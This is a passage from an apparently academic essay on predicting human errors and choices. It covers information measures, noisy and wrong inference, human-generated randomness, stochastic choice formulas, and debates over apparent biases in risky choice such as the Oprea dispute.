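In the game of rock-paper-scissors described earlier, Y is the opponent's move and X is the encrypted message that contains it. Without the message, the lowest expected loss is 1.58 bits. If the family includes a model that can break the cipher, the loss with the message is zero, and the message carries 1.58 bits of V-information. If no model in the family can break it, the loss stays at about 1.58 bits, and the V-information is close to zero. The usual measure, Shannon's mutual information, is 1.58 bits in both cases because it equals the V-information for a family that contains every possible function.

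V-information also depends on direction. If a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, as in Yudkowsky's lists of hashes, its input carries far more usable information about its output than the output does about the input.

Computation can also create V-information, though not Shannon information. Suppose a clerk makes most of her slips at the end of a shift. A simple model that receives only the date and time of each entry may be unable to use them to predict her slips. If someone first converts each time into hours since the shift began, the same model can predict when slips are likely, although the conversion adds no new facts.

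*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) applies a version of the measure to single cases, where it can be negative. The writer from the first section misspells "definitely" three times in four, while the population rate is one in four. When she misspells it, knowing who she is cuts the log loss from 2 bits to 0.42, a gain of 1.58 bits. When she spells it correctly, the same knowledge raises the loss by 1.58 bits. Averaged over her spellings, the gain is 0.79 bits.

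Adding models to a family never raises its V-entropy, because the original models are all still available. But a predictor has to find the best model from a limited number of examples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating V-information, and the bound grows with the flexibility of the family and shrinks as the number of examples increases. A predictor that moves to a more flexible family without more data can therefore predict worse.

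### Separating structure from randomness

V-information does not count the cost of the model itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, include it. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to a dataset X, and generate samples like it, within a time limit T. From these they choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is its expected log loss on the whole dataset. Their sum is the length of a message that states the program and then uses it to encode the data. The length of the best program, |P*|, is the *epiplexity* of the data, S_T(X), and measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can learn. The best program's expected loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X), and measures what is random to that observer.

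Whether an error counts as systematic or random depends partly on the amount of data. Suppose adding one writer's misspelling habit to a program takes 40 bits and saves 0.79 bits each time the word occurs. Including the habit shortens the total only if the word occurs at least 51 times. In a shorter text, the best program leaves it out, and the bits needed to encode the misspellings become part of the time-bounded entropy, even though the writer is just as consistent.

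For pseudorandom generators, Finzi and colleagues prove that the two quantities behave as intuition suggests. If a generator turns a seed of k bits into n bits, then for an observer limited to polynomial time

n − 2 − nε(k) < H_Poly ≤ n + c and S_Poly ≤ c + nε(k)

Here c is a constant and ε(k) is the observer's negligible advantage over guessing. Nearly all of the output counts as random and almost none as structure, although its Shannon entropy is only k bits. The amounts of randomness and structure are almost the same for real coin flips. An observer who fails to predict a sequence therefore can't conclude that it is truly random, because a fixed rule that takes too much computation to discover would look the same.

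More computing time never increases the sum of the two quantities, but it can change how much of the data falls under each. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, producing recognisable shapes that move across it. An observer with unlimited time can run the rules. An observer with less time does better by learning the shapes and how they move, which takes a longer program than the one that produced the data. The same could happen with a person's mistakes. A predictor with enough time to run the person's faulty procedure needs only that procedure, while a predictor with less time may have to learn many separate regularities in its results.

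In a chaotic system, small differences grow until nobody can predict the system's state, but an observer can still learn how often each state occurs. Similarly, someone may know how often a typist slips without knowing when.

The division is hard to measure because nobody can search through all possible programs. Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. Their simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss, so the result depends on the network and how they trained it.

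### Wrong inference and noisy inference

People also work from limited information, and their methods of inference can make their responses look random. In many models of perception and choice, all the variability in a person's responses comes from noise in the nervous system. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argue in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that in complex tasks most of this variability comes from using the wrong method of inference.

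In their first example, a politician gets two polls every week, one of 900 people and one of 100. The best estimate of his approval gives the first poll a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1, but he doesn't know the sample sizes, so he takes a simple average. If his true approval is always 60 per cent, the best estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points from week to week, and his average has one of about 2.6. The wrong weights account for 64 per cent of the variance in his estimates, although he adds no randomness.

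Someone who sees only the politician's estimates will treat this extra variation as noise, but someone who sees both polls and knows that he averages them can predict his estimate exactly every week. The variation is systematic only to a predictor that has his evidence and knows the rule he applies to it.

Beck and colleagues simulated a similar effect in vision. Two detectors judged which way a striped pattern was tilted, with a little noise added to each image. The first used the best possible filter, and the second used one designed for stripes of a different width. The second detector's responses had a standard deviation 54 times as large as the first's. Neither detector's responses would have varied without the image noise, so the wrong filter had amplified existing noise. In a simulated network that combined sight and sound, random firing in single neurons mattered little because it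 averaged out over a large population. Giving too much weight to the less reliable sense caused a loss that adding neurons could not offset.

They think such approximations are unavoidable in hard tasks, because exact inference often takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. A program for reading handwritten digits, for instance, might use a few simple shapes to approximate all the ways a 2 can look. It would then mistake some tilted 2s for 3s, even with no internal noise. If a person read digits this way, their mistakes would seem random to anyone who recorded only which digit was shown and what the person answered. But the person would make the same mistake every time they saw the same image, so showing an image twice can distinguish a wrong rule from noise.

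*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that includes this test. Participants saw 2 to 16 striped patterns, or "cards", at about three per second, and judged which of two or three decks the cards came from. Each deck favoured a different tilt, so each card gave weak evidence, and the best strategy was to add up the evidence. Participants did better with more cards, but never as well as this strategy would have done.

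The number of cards helps to separate three possible sources of this shortfall: noise in seeing the cards, noise in interpreting and adding up the evidence (inference), and noise in choosing the response. Noise in choosing should be the same for long and short sequences, while the other two kinds should accumulate with each card, as the variability in participants' choices did. Poor eyesight could explain the results only if people needed a difference of about 20 degrees to tell two tilts apart, but in a separate test they needed only 2.4 degrees. When Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted all three sources together, they attributed 89 per cent of the variability in one experiment and 96 per cent in another to inference.

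The inference could still have been consistently wrong, and *Noise in Cognition* cautions that deterministic calculations could produce such inefficiencies. In a third experiment, with 18 participants, the researchers secretly showed every sequence twice, at different times. The repeats reveal the effect of any fixed bias, even one that nobody has identified. Fixed biases accounted for 33 per cent of the departure from the best strategy with two decks and 37 per cent with three, and the remaining two-thirds or so did not repeat. The biases included giving too much weight to recent cards and to cards close to vertical or horizontal.

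A bias that drifted during the session could look like noise in this analysis. The researchers therefore compared the first half of the experiment with the second, and pairs of repeats close together with pairs far apart. The estimates did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that imprecise inference puts a low upper limit on how predictable human choices can be under uncertainty.

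That conclusion holds for a predictor that sees the cards and the earlier trials. The limit might be different for someone with a recording of brain activity, because anything that changes quickly from one trial to the next counts as noise here. The result is also consistent with part of Beck and colleagues' argument. If a wrong method amplifies a small amount of neural noise, as the wrong filter did, repeated trials will give different choices, and the repetition test will count all of the amplified noise as random.

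The two papers also concern tasks of different difficulty. Beck and colleagues expect wrong inference to matter most in complex tasks such as recognising objects, whereas Drugowitsch and colleagues tested a fairly simple one, adding up evidence from tilted stripes. The share of error due to fixed biases hardly changed when they added a third deck, but this made the task only slightly more complex. Their experiment is good evidence that inference itself can be noisy, but weaker evidence about how much of the error in harder tasks repeats.

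Other researchers have tried not to treat the two explanations as rivals. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends testing every combination of strategy and precision, since a person can apply the right method imprecisely or a crude method exactly. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* divides variable errors into intrinsic noise and oversensitivity to particular observations. A predictor that has the observations can in principle use them to predict the errors of oversensitivity, but not the noise.

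### People who try to be random

When people try to produce random sequences, they depart from randomness in ways that make their choices easier to predict. Angelike and Musch (2024), in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*, describe a basic consensus that people generally fall into systematic patterns. The best known is the alternation bias, a tendency to switch between heads and tails more often than a fair coin would.

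A simple program can count what a person did after each recent pattern and predict the most common continuation. If someone making up coin flips switches between heads and tails 60 per cent of the time, a program that always predicts a switch is right 60 per cent of the time. The entropy is still 0.97 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin, so even an obvious bias leaves most of the sequence unpredictable.

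How much a program can predict depends on how many previous flips it uses. Suppose someone repeats two heads and two tails over and over. After either a head or a tail, the next flip is equally often a head or a tail, so a program that uses only the last flip does no better than chance and has a loss of 1 bit. A program that uses the last two flips can predict every flip, because the same pair is always followed by the same result. For example, a tail always follows two heads. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* notes that, in real data, a model that used only the previous flip similarly could not account for longer patterns in people's behaviour.

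The imaginary coin flips that Fudenberg and colleagues collected give a rough estimate of how far such programs beat chance. Their lookup table reduced the error by 2.4 per cent, which implies that the chance of heads after a given pattern typically differed from one half by about 8 percentage points. A program using the table would therefore guess right at most about 58 per cent of the time and save about 0.02 bits per flip. The table combined everyone's flips, though, so one person's unusual habits counted as noise. A program that followed a single person through a longer sequence might do better.

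Digits allow more varied habits than coin flips. In *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012) had twenty people each produce two random sequences of 300 numbers and looked for the patterns the participants used most. They counted the edits needed to turn one string of numbers into another, so that they could recognise variations of a pattern as well as exact repeats.

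Whether a human sequence looks biased also depends on the test. In *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception*, people watched the output of a random source and then produced their own sequences of two symbols. The expected frequencies of short subsequences differed greatly from those of a fair process. On other measures, such as the rate at which a given subsequence occurred at all, the sequences were remarkably close to a fair process. A predictor relies on how each item depends on the ones before it, so a sequence can look random by some of these measures and still be partly predictable.

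In *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024) set out to explain why people are noisier than they should be in many tasks but too predictable when they try to be random. They suggest that the mind handles uncertainty by drawing possible answers one after another, each close to the last. Answers to a single question would then vary, but consecutive answers would still resemble each other. They found the same departures from randomness when people generated items from distributions they had only just learned. People had little time to form habits for these distributions, which counts against an older theory that people produce randomness by suppressing their habits. If Castillo and colleagues are right, one process could look random to a predictor with a single answer and patterned to one with a whole sequence.

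### Random exploration

In the Horizon Task, people's choices become harder to predict when they have a reason to explore, even though nobody asks them to behave randomly. Participants choose between two slot machines with different average payouts. The experimenters dictate the first four choices to control what participants learn about each machine. Participants then make either one free choice or six. When they have six, trying the machine that looks worse can be worthwhile, because what they learn may help with later choices. The first free choice is more variable in these longer games, and psychologists call the extra variability random exploration.

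In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked whether this variability is random or whether the usual model is too simple to predict it. That model has three parameters: a bonus for the less familiar machine, a preference for the left or right side, and a level of decision noise. They combined earlier studies with 1,392 participants and 169,376 games, and trained seven kinds of neural network to predict the first free choice. If the variability followed a hidden pattern, flexible networks should have improved predictions more in the long games and reduced the gap between the two conditions.

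Networks that also received each participant's identity predicted better overall than the usual model. Their losses were between 0.61 and 0.69 bits per choice, compared with 0.78 for the usual model and 1 for a predictor that gives each machine an equal chance. Between 12 and 21 per cent of the usual model's loss was therefore avoidable. The gap in accuracy remained in every analysis.

| Predictor | Accuracy, short games | Accuracy, long games | Gap in points |
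|---|---|---|---|
| Usual model, one fit for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% | 7.5 |
| Usual model, one fit per person | 79.9% | 73.7% | 6.1 |
| Networks without identity | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 |
| Networks with identity | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 |
| Usual model, first game only | 88.1% | 76.7% | 11.3 |
| Networks, first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% | 7.5 |
| Networks with history of earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% | 5.4 |

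Without information about who was choosing, the networks were hardly more accurate than the usual model, so flexibility alone did not help much. With that information, their accuracy rose by 2.8 points in the long games and 0.8 in the short ones. Some of what looked like random exploration in the average participant therefore came from stable personal habits. Fitting the usual model separately to each person had much less effect, and accuracy in the short games fell slightly. Each participant played about 120 games, which left only about 60 first choices in each condition for learning that person's habits. The networks could combine what they learned about one person with patterns from everyone else.

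Luo and colleagues used first games alone to check that the gap does not come from experience with the task. The gap is smaller for the networks than for the usual model, but the networks did worse in both conditions, so the smaller gap is not evidence that they found more structure. The test set is also only a tenth of the 1,392 first games, or about 140, so a gap of 7.5 points is about as large as its standard error. The main evidence is the gap in the full dataset.

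The test of history was also limited because the networks received the instructed choices and payouts from earlier games but not the participants' own free choices. If a person explores because she didn't explore in the previous game, these networks could not have learned this pattern.

In the long games, choices became more predictable as fewer choices remained, which fits the idea that people vary their behaviour more when exploring is useful. But a person could vary their behaviour this way without true randomness, for example by following a rule that depends on something the researchers did not record. Luo and colleagues list where people were looking, small movements, attention, arousal and boredom as examples. Their paper's title makes a stronger claim than their discussion, where they acknowledge that the remaining gap does not by itself establish true randomness.

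Better networks alone could not settle whether the remaining error is random, because they cannot recover information missing from the records and may miss a rule that takes too much data or computation to learn. Luo and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which Wang and colleagues repeated identical games. Some of the variation was consistent across repeats and much was not, but repeating a game does not reproduce the participant's state of mind or the games that came before it. Kulveit's comparison with a lottery may fit the remaining error for a predictor that has only the game records. A predictor that also had eye tracking, pupil size and heart rate, which Luo and colleagues suggest recording, might find that some of that error is systematic.

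## Formulas for random error and the biases they can produce

After using all the available information about a person and a situation, a predictor must still estimate how often the remaining errors occur. Errors are usually more common when options are close in value, because people are more likely to confuse them. Economists and psychologists use a few simple formulas to convert the difference in value between two options into the probability of choosing each. Random error can also shift people's average answer, and this shift is easy to mistake for a bias.

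### Four formulas on one pair of options

Suppose a woman who cares only about the average payout can choose between $5 for sure and a 50 per cent chance of $8. The sure payment has a utility of 5 and the gamble a utility of 4, so the gap is 1. If she takes the gamble, she makes an error, given her own aims.

The softmax rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, gives the probability that she chooses option A over option B as

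P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U_A − U_B)))

where U_A and U_B are the utilities and β is her consistency. With β = 1 she takes the sure payment 73 per cent of the time, and with β = 3 she takes it 95 per cent of the time. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit she always takes the better option. When there are more than two options, the probability of each is proportional to e^(βU). One way to derive the rule is to add a random error to each utility and let her take the option with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), the result is exactly softmax.

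A constant tremble is simpler. With probability ε she picks at random, and otherwise she takes the better option, so

P(better option) = 1 − ε/2

A tremble of 0.1 gives 95 per cent.

Another formula adds a normally distributed error to the difference in utility:

P(A) = Φ((U_A − U_B)/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 1, she takes the sure payment 84 per cent of the time. Setting σ to about 1.62 gives the same 73 per cent as softmax with β = 1.

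Evidence-accumulation models also predict how long a choice takes. In the simplest version, called drift diffusion, a running total of evidence starts at zero. It drifts towards the better option at a rate v = k(U_A − U_B), where k is a constant, and random noise pushes it up and down along the way. She chooses A when the total reaches +a and B when it reaches −a. If the noise has a variance of 1 per second, then

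P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

With k = 0.5 and a = 1, she takes the sure payment 73 per cent of the time and decides in 0.92 seconds on average. If she is more careful and waits for three times as much evidence, she takes it 95 per cent of the time but needs 5.4 seconds on average. In this model, the choice probabilities match those of softmax with β = 2ak, so a person can be more consistent because she is more careful.

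The table compares the formulas when both payouts are multiplied by two and by ten.

| Formula | Original stakes (gap 1) | Doubled (gap 2) | Ten times (gap 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 99.995% |
| Softmax, β = 3 | 95.3% | 99.8% | over 99.999% |
| Tremble, ε = 0.1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Normal error, σ = 1.62 | 73.1% | 89.1% | over 99.999% |
| Drift diffusion, k = 0.5, a = 1 | 73.1% in 0.92 s | 88.1% in 0.76 s | 99.995% in 0.20 s |

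### Where the formulas fail

Softmax with β = 1 and normal error with σ = 1.62 make nearly identical predictions at ordinary stakes but very different ones at high stakes. At ten times the stakes, softmax predicts one error in about 22,000 choices, and normal error predicts one in nearly three billion. If she takes the gamble, the log loss is about 14 bits under softmax and 31 bits under normal error, compared with 4.3 bits under the tremble. People sometimes press the wrong button however much is at stake, so it makes sense to add a small tremble to the other formulas. A tremble of 0.02 limits the loss from any one surprising choice to about 6.6 bits and adds about 0.01 bits to the loss on each unsurprising high-stakes choice.

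A model with only a tremble predicts the same error rate whether the options differ by a cent or by a thousand dollars, but people make more errors when the options are close in value.

The formulas also ignore how easy the options are to compare. If the choice is between $5 for sure and $4 for sure, the gap is still 1, so softmax with β = 1 predicts that people will take the $4 27 per cent of the time, though almost nobody would. Enke and Shubatt (2023) found that complexity makes choices between lotteries much noisier, and that it explains a larger fraction of the estimated errors than closeness to indifference does. They also warn that this can produce spurious risk aversion. Suppose a gamble is better than a sure payment by 1 unit, and a person's consistency is 3 for simple gambles but 1 for complicated ones. She takes the simple gamble 95 per cent of the time and the complicated one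 73 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes a consistency of 3 throughout will conclude that the complicated gamble is better by only a third of a unit, and will wrongly attribute the lower value to risk aversion.

Softmax also mishandles duplicates when there are three or more options. If the experimenter adds a second copy of the gamble to the original pair, the predicted probability of taking the sure payment falls from 73 to 58 per cent, even though a person who noticed that the gambles were identical would have no reason to choose differently.

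In the drift diffusion model, higher stakes make choices faster, because a larger gap in value between the options speeds up the drift. But people often take longer over choices that matter. The model can explain this only if they also raise the threshold, and the basic version has no rule for when they do so. The basic version also predicts that errors take as long on average as correct choices, whereas in many experiments they are slower. Researchers deal with this by letting the drift rate vary from one trial to the next. Unlike the other formulas, the model can use data on response times. *Analyzing the Impact of Choice Complexity on Risky Choices* applies it to lotteries that vary in the complexity of their probabilities or payouts, or in their number of outcomes, and reports that complexity affects response times, consistency and risk-taking.

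### When more risk aversion predicts more risk-taking

Economists often estimate how much people dislike risk by combining a utility function with softmax or normal error. Apesteguia and Ballester (2018) proved in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that in common models of this kind, the predicted probability of choosing the riskier option can rise as risk aversion increases.

The same pair of options can illustrate the problem. Suppose the utility of x dollars is

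u(x) = (1 − e^(−rx)) / r

where a larger r means more risk aversion, and r close to zero means caring only about the average payout. With softmax and β = 1, the predictions are as follows.

| Risk aversion r | Sure payment worth as much as the gamble | Utility gap in favour of $5 | Predicted rate of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | $4.00 | 1.00 | 27% |
| 0.15 | $2.87 | 1.19 | 23% |
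| 1 | $0.69 | 0.49 | 38% |
| 2 | $0.35 | 0.25 | 44% |

Someone with r = 2 would trade the gamble for 35 cents, but the model predicts that she will choose it over $5 almost half the time. This happens because a high r flattens the utility function, which shrinks the differences in utility between large payouts towards zero while the noise stays the same size. Extreme risk aversion and random choice therefore produce similar predictions. An analyst who sees someone take the gamble 38 per cent of the time could conclude that she is very averse to risk, when she may just be careless.

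Apesteguia and Ballester recommend putting the randomness in the person's taste for risk. In such a *random parameter model*, she draws a value of r for each choice and takes the best option for that value. She would take the gamble only if r fell below about −0.13, meaning that she liked risk at that moment. Raising all her values of r by the same amount can then only make her less likely to take the gamble. But this model never predicts that anyone will take $4 over $5, since more money is better at every value of r, so a tremble is still needed to account for slips.

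### Errors that persist from one step to the next

All these formulas treat each choice as an independent random draw. If the woman takes the gamble ten times in a row, softmax with fixed utilities still gives the sure payment a probability of 73 per cent on the eleventh. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) proposed a version that drops this assumption.

They start from the usual way of applying Boltzmann rationality to a series of actions, which makes the probability of a whole course of action proportional to e^(β × total reward), with later rewards counting for less. They show that in this model, once the current state is given, nothing the person did earlier helps to predict the next action. Their example is a commuter with three routes to work who has taken the longer route A for four days. If the predictor knows the commuter wants the shortest route, the model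 still predicts the shortest one, route B, on the fifth day.

Laidlaw and Dragan apply the formula to policies instead. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state, and J(π) is the expected total reward of following it. The *Boltzmann policy distribution* is

p(π) ∝ e^(βJ(π))

Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but each person keeps the same policy, so a predictor can learn about it from what the person does.

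Suppose she can follow only one of two policies when choosing between the sure payment and the gamble. The first takes the sure payment 95 per cent of the time, and the second takes the gamble 95 per cent of the time. Their expected payouts per choice differ by 0.9 in favour of the first, so with β = 1 the first policy starts with a probability of 71 per cent, and the predictor expects the sure payment with a probability of 69 per cent. After she takes the gamble once, Bayes' rule lowers these probabilities to 11 per cent and 15 per cent. Under softmax, her later gambles would count as random errors, but this predictor has learned to expect them.

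Realistic tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the current state and a random vector of 1,000 numbers. Each vector produces a different policy. The training rewarded policies that did well but also kept them diverse. They then sampled 50,000 policies, simulated a game with each, and trained another network to predict the next action from the game so far. They needed no human data, but they did need to know the players' goal.

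The Boltzmann policy distribution was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The games lasted about three minutes and used three kitchen layouts. In all three layouts, neither Boltzmann rationality nor a policy trained to play optimally with a copy of itself predicted the players' actions better than random guessing. The Boltzmann policy distribution did almost as well as a network trained on far more human data, taken from other people's games.

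Most of the recorded actions in this comparison were "stay", which means doing nothing, so a model could score well by predicting inactivity. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these actions, Boltzmann rationality did better, though still worse than the other two methods. A version of their own method with no information about rewards predicted about as well as the full version when the "stay" actions were included, but poorly when they were removed. This suggests that knowing the players' goal helps to predict what they do when they act.

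They also used each model of human behaviour to train a partner for the game. Partners trained with the policy distribution generally scored better than those trained with Boltzmann rationality, but their teammate was a network imitating human players, not a person. Partners with a memory of the teammate's earlier actions did about as well as those without one. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that people's habits can be predicted than that a partner can make use of them.

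In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) proposed letting consistency (β) vary with the situation, so that it is high in states a person handles well and low in confusing ones. This would address the problem with complexity described earlier, but Lerner did not run the planned experiments with human data.

### How random misreadings shift an average

Random errors cancel in an average only if they are equally likely to go in either direction. Near the end of a scale, they are more likely to go toward the middle, because there is more room on that side. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2014) uses this fact to explain several well-known biases in judgments of probability.

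In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by recalling past cases and counting those in which it happened. Each case has a probability d of being misread, so that a case of rain counts as dry or a dry one as rain. If the true proportion is p, the average estimate is

(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

With d = 0.1, true probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 give average estimates of 0.14 and 0.86. When an event is rare, non-events far outnumber events, so more non-events are misread as events than events as non-events. On average, people would therefore overestimate rare events and underestimate common ones, even though every misreading is random and they otherwise follow the rules of probability.

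The model can be tested because the shift should cancel in some combinations of estimates. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Each average estimate contains one extra d. Two of the terms have a plus sign and two have a minus sign, so the d's cancel and the average of the combination should still be zero. In another combination,

P(A and not B) + P(B) − P(A or B) = 0

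two terms have a plus sign and only one has a minus sign, so the average should be d.

Suppose A has a probability of 0.3, B has 0.4, and A and B together have 0.1. The average estimates with d = 0.1 are as follows.

| Event | True probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| A or B | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| A and not B | 0.2 | 0.26 |

In the first combination, 0.34 + 0.42 − 0.18 − 0.58 equals zero, although all four estimates are wrong. In the second, 0.26 + 0.42 − 0.58 equals 0.10.

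Costello and Watts analysed two experiments and found that, on average, people's judgments came very close to probability theory for combinations of judgments in which the model predicts that errors cancel. Other combinations departed from probability theory in the direction the model predicts. These results are hard to explain if people use shortcuts unrelated to probability, because the errors from those shortcuts would have to happen to cancel in the same combinations.

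But the shift may not come from misreading. In the Bayesian sampler, a rival model that Zhu, Sanborn and Chater published in 2020, people know that a few remembered cases are an unreliable guide and deliberately move their estimates towards one half. If someone recalls eight cases and adds one imaginary case in which the event happened and one in which it did not, her average estimate is (8p + 1)/10. This equals 0.8p + 0.1, which is also what a misreading rate of 0.1 gives, so the shift cancels in the same combinations of estimates.

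The conjunction fallacy is also a problem for the simplest version of the misreading model. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, most people judged that a woman named Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Random error can reverse the order of two estimates, but with one misreading rate the average estimate for "A and B" can never exceed the average for A, so it is hard to explain why a large majority would make the error. Costello and Watts allow a higher misreading rate for combined events. If A has a true probability of 0.05 and "A and B" has 0.04, misreading rates of 0.10 and 0.15 give average estimates of 0.14 and 0.18. The extra parameter solves the problem, but the errors in the combinations no longer cancel exactly, which weakens the model's most distinctive prediction.

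### The common ratio effect

Noise can also produce apparent violations of expected utility theory, in which a person weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. In a famous example from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, 80 per cent of respondents preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, 65 per cent preferred the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to the 25 per cent chance of 3,000. In expected utility theory, dividing both probabilities by the same number cannot change which option is better. The reversal in preference is called the common ratio effect, and economists have usually taken it as evidence that people give special weight to certainty.

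Dividing the probabilities also makes the options closer in value. In the pair used above, $5 for sure becomes a 25 per cent chance of $5, and a 50 per cent chance of $8 becomes a 12.5 per cent chance. The gap in value falls from 1 to 0.25, and softmax with β = 1 predicts that the woman will choose the safer option 56 per cent of the time instead of 73 per cent. Her choices move towards an even split even though her preferences have not changed. If the riskier option were better, the same noise would make her choose the safer option more often, so the direction of the effect depends on the amounts the experimenter chooses.

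Softmax cannot explain all of the 1979 result. If 80 per cent choose the safer option in the first question, and people are equally consistent in both questions, softmax implies that at least 56 per cent should choose the safer option in the second, whatever mix of tastes people have. Only 35 per cent did. The data do not rule out other forms of noise, such as noise that is greater in one question than in the other.

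McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, argued that without strong assumptions about noise, we can learn little from such choices about whether people have the preference. They used pairs of valuations instead. For example, a participant could name the sure payment they value as much as a 50 per cent chance of $8, and then the prize they would need for a 25 per cent chance of winning it to be as good as a 12.5 per cent chance of $8. Expected utility theory requires the two amounts to be equal. Noise scatters the answers, but if it affects both equally, it does not create an average difference between the two amounts.

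An online experiment with 900 participants produced no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference. The researchers also gave the same participants pairs of choices and showed how noise could produce the common ratio effect in people without the preference. This makes choice experiments much weaker evidence for a preference than economists had assumed. Some participants could still have the preference while others depart from expected utility in the opposite direction.

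*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) found the effect highly robust in choices between risky options, in experiments with more than 4,000 people. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2024 study. The results are compatible because the 2026 finding is about a pattern in choices, while the 2024 finding is about whether that pattern reveals a preference.

### The dispute over riskless lotteries

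People tend to pay more than the average payout for a small chance of a gain and less than the average payout for a large chance. With losses, they tend to pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of losing and less than the average loss to avoid a large chance. Prospect theory explains this *fourfold pattern* by assuming that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested whether the pattern also appears when there is no risk.

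Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, such as a set in which 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. In a lottery, the participant received the contents of one box chosen at random. In what Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the participant received the average of all the boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain, so any other valuation of the mirror is a mistake. In the main experiment, 184 people each valued 12 lotteries and 12 mirrors by choosing between the boxes and a list of sure payments that rose in steps of $1.

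The fourfold pattern was on average 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, was 80 per cent as strong. People who showed more of these patterns in mirrors also tended to show more of them in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14 per cent showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk consists of systematic mistakes that people make because the options are hard to value.

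Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu circulated a comment on the paper in February 2025. They attributed the result to measurement error from a confusing design (Wu, 2025, *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*). On Data Colada, a blog about research methods, Simonsohn explained how random answers could produce the fourfold pattern.

Suppose the list runs from $0 to $25, and a participant answers one question in five at random, with those answers averaging $12.50. If her true value for a 10 per cent chance of $25 is $2.50, her average answer is 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50, or $4.50. For a 90 per cent chance, her average answer is $20.50 instead of $22.50. She seems to treat a 10 per cent chance as 18 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as 82 per cent. This is Costello and Watts's formula with a misreading rate of 0.1, although here the noise is in her answers, not her memory.

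The cause matters for prediction if the format of the question changes. Suppose the participant now chooses between a 10 per cent chance of $25 and $4 for sure. A predictor that treats $4.50 as her true value will predict that she takes the gamble. But if the $4.50 came from her answering one question in five at random, and she still does so, she will choose the sure $4 in 90 per cent of cases.

There is good evidence that Oprea's data are noisy. About three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors at their exact worth and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Data Colada also reports that 21 per cent of participants, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies, gave answers that made no sense under any theory, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance. The rate was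 12.4 per cent even among those who made no comprehension errors.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objected that the critics' main result depends on using medians. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, average valuations of mirrors still departed from their true worth in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained about as strong. He also pointed out that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants. The error rate on mirrors fell by more than half from the first question to the last, and only 12 per cent of all mistakes were both on the last question and consistent with confusing mirrors and lotteries.

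These points are good evidence against the idea that most participants mistook mirrors for lotteries, but weaker evidence against random answering. In a later reply to Data Colada, Oprea stressed that people's errors were about three times as likely to go in the direction prospect theory predicts as in the opposite direction. But random answers would also err mostly in that direction. On a list from $0 to $25, three-quarters of random answers to a 25 per cent chance of $25 are above its expected value of $6.25, and for a 10 per cent chance nine-tenths are too high. The correlation doesn't rule out random answering either, because someone who answers carelessly in one task probably does so in the other, as the revised comment of July 2025 argues.

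Part of the disagreement is about what to call the noise. Oprea counts careless or low-effort answers as a response to complexity, while Simonsohn calls them measurement error. In a response to Simonsohn's first post, Oprea denied that his paper rejects prospect theory, which he regards as a description of behaviour whatever its cause. They still disagree about earlier experiments. Simonsohn argues that those experiments were much less confusing and that the noise in Oprea's data is therefore a poor guide to the noise in the earlier data.

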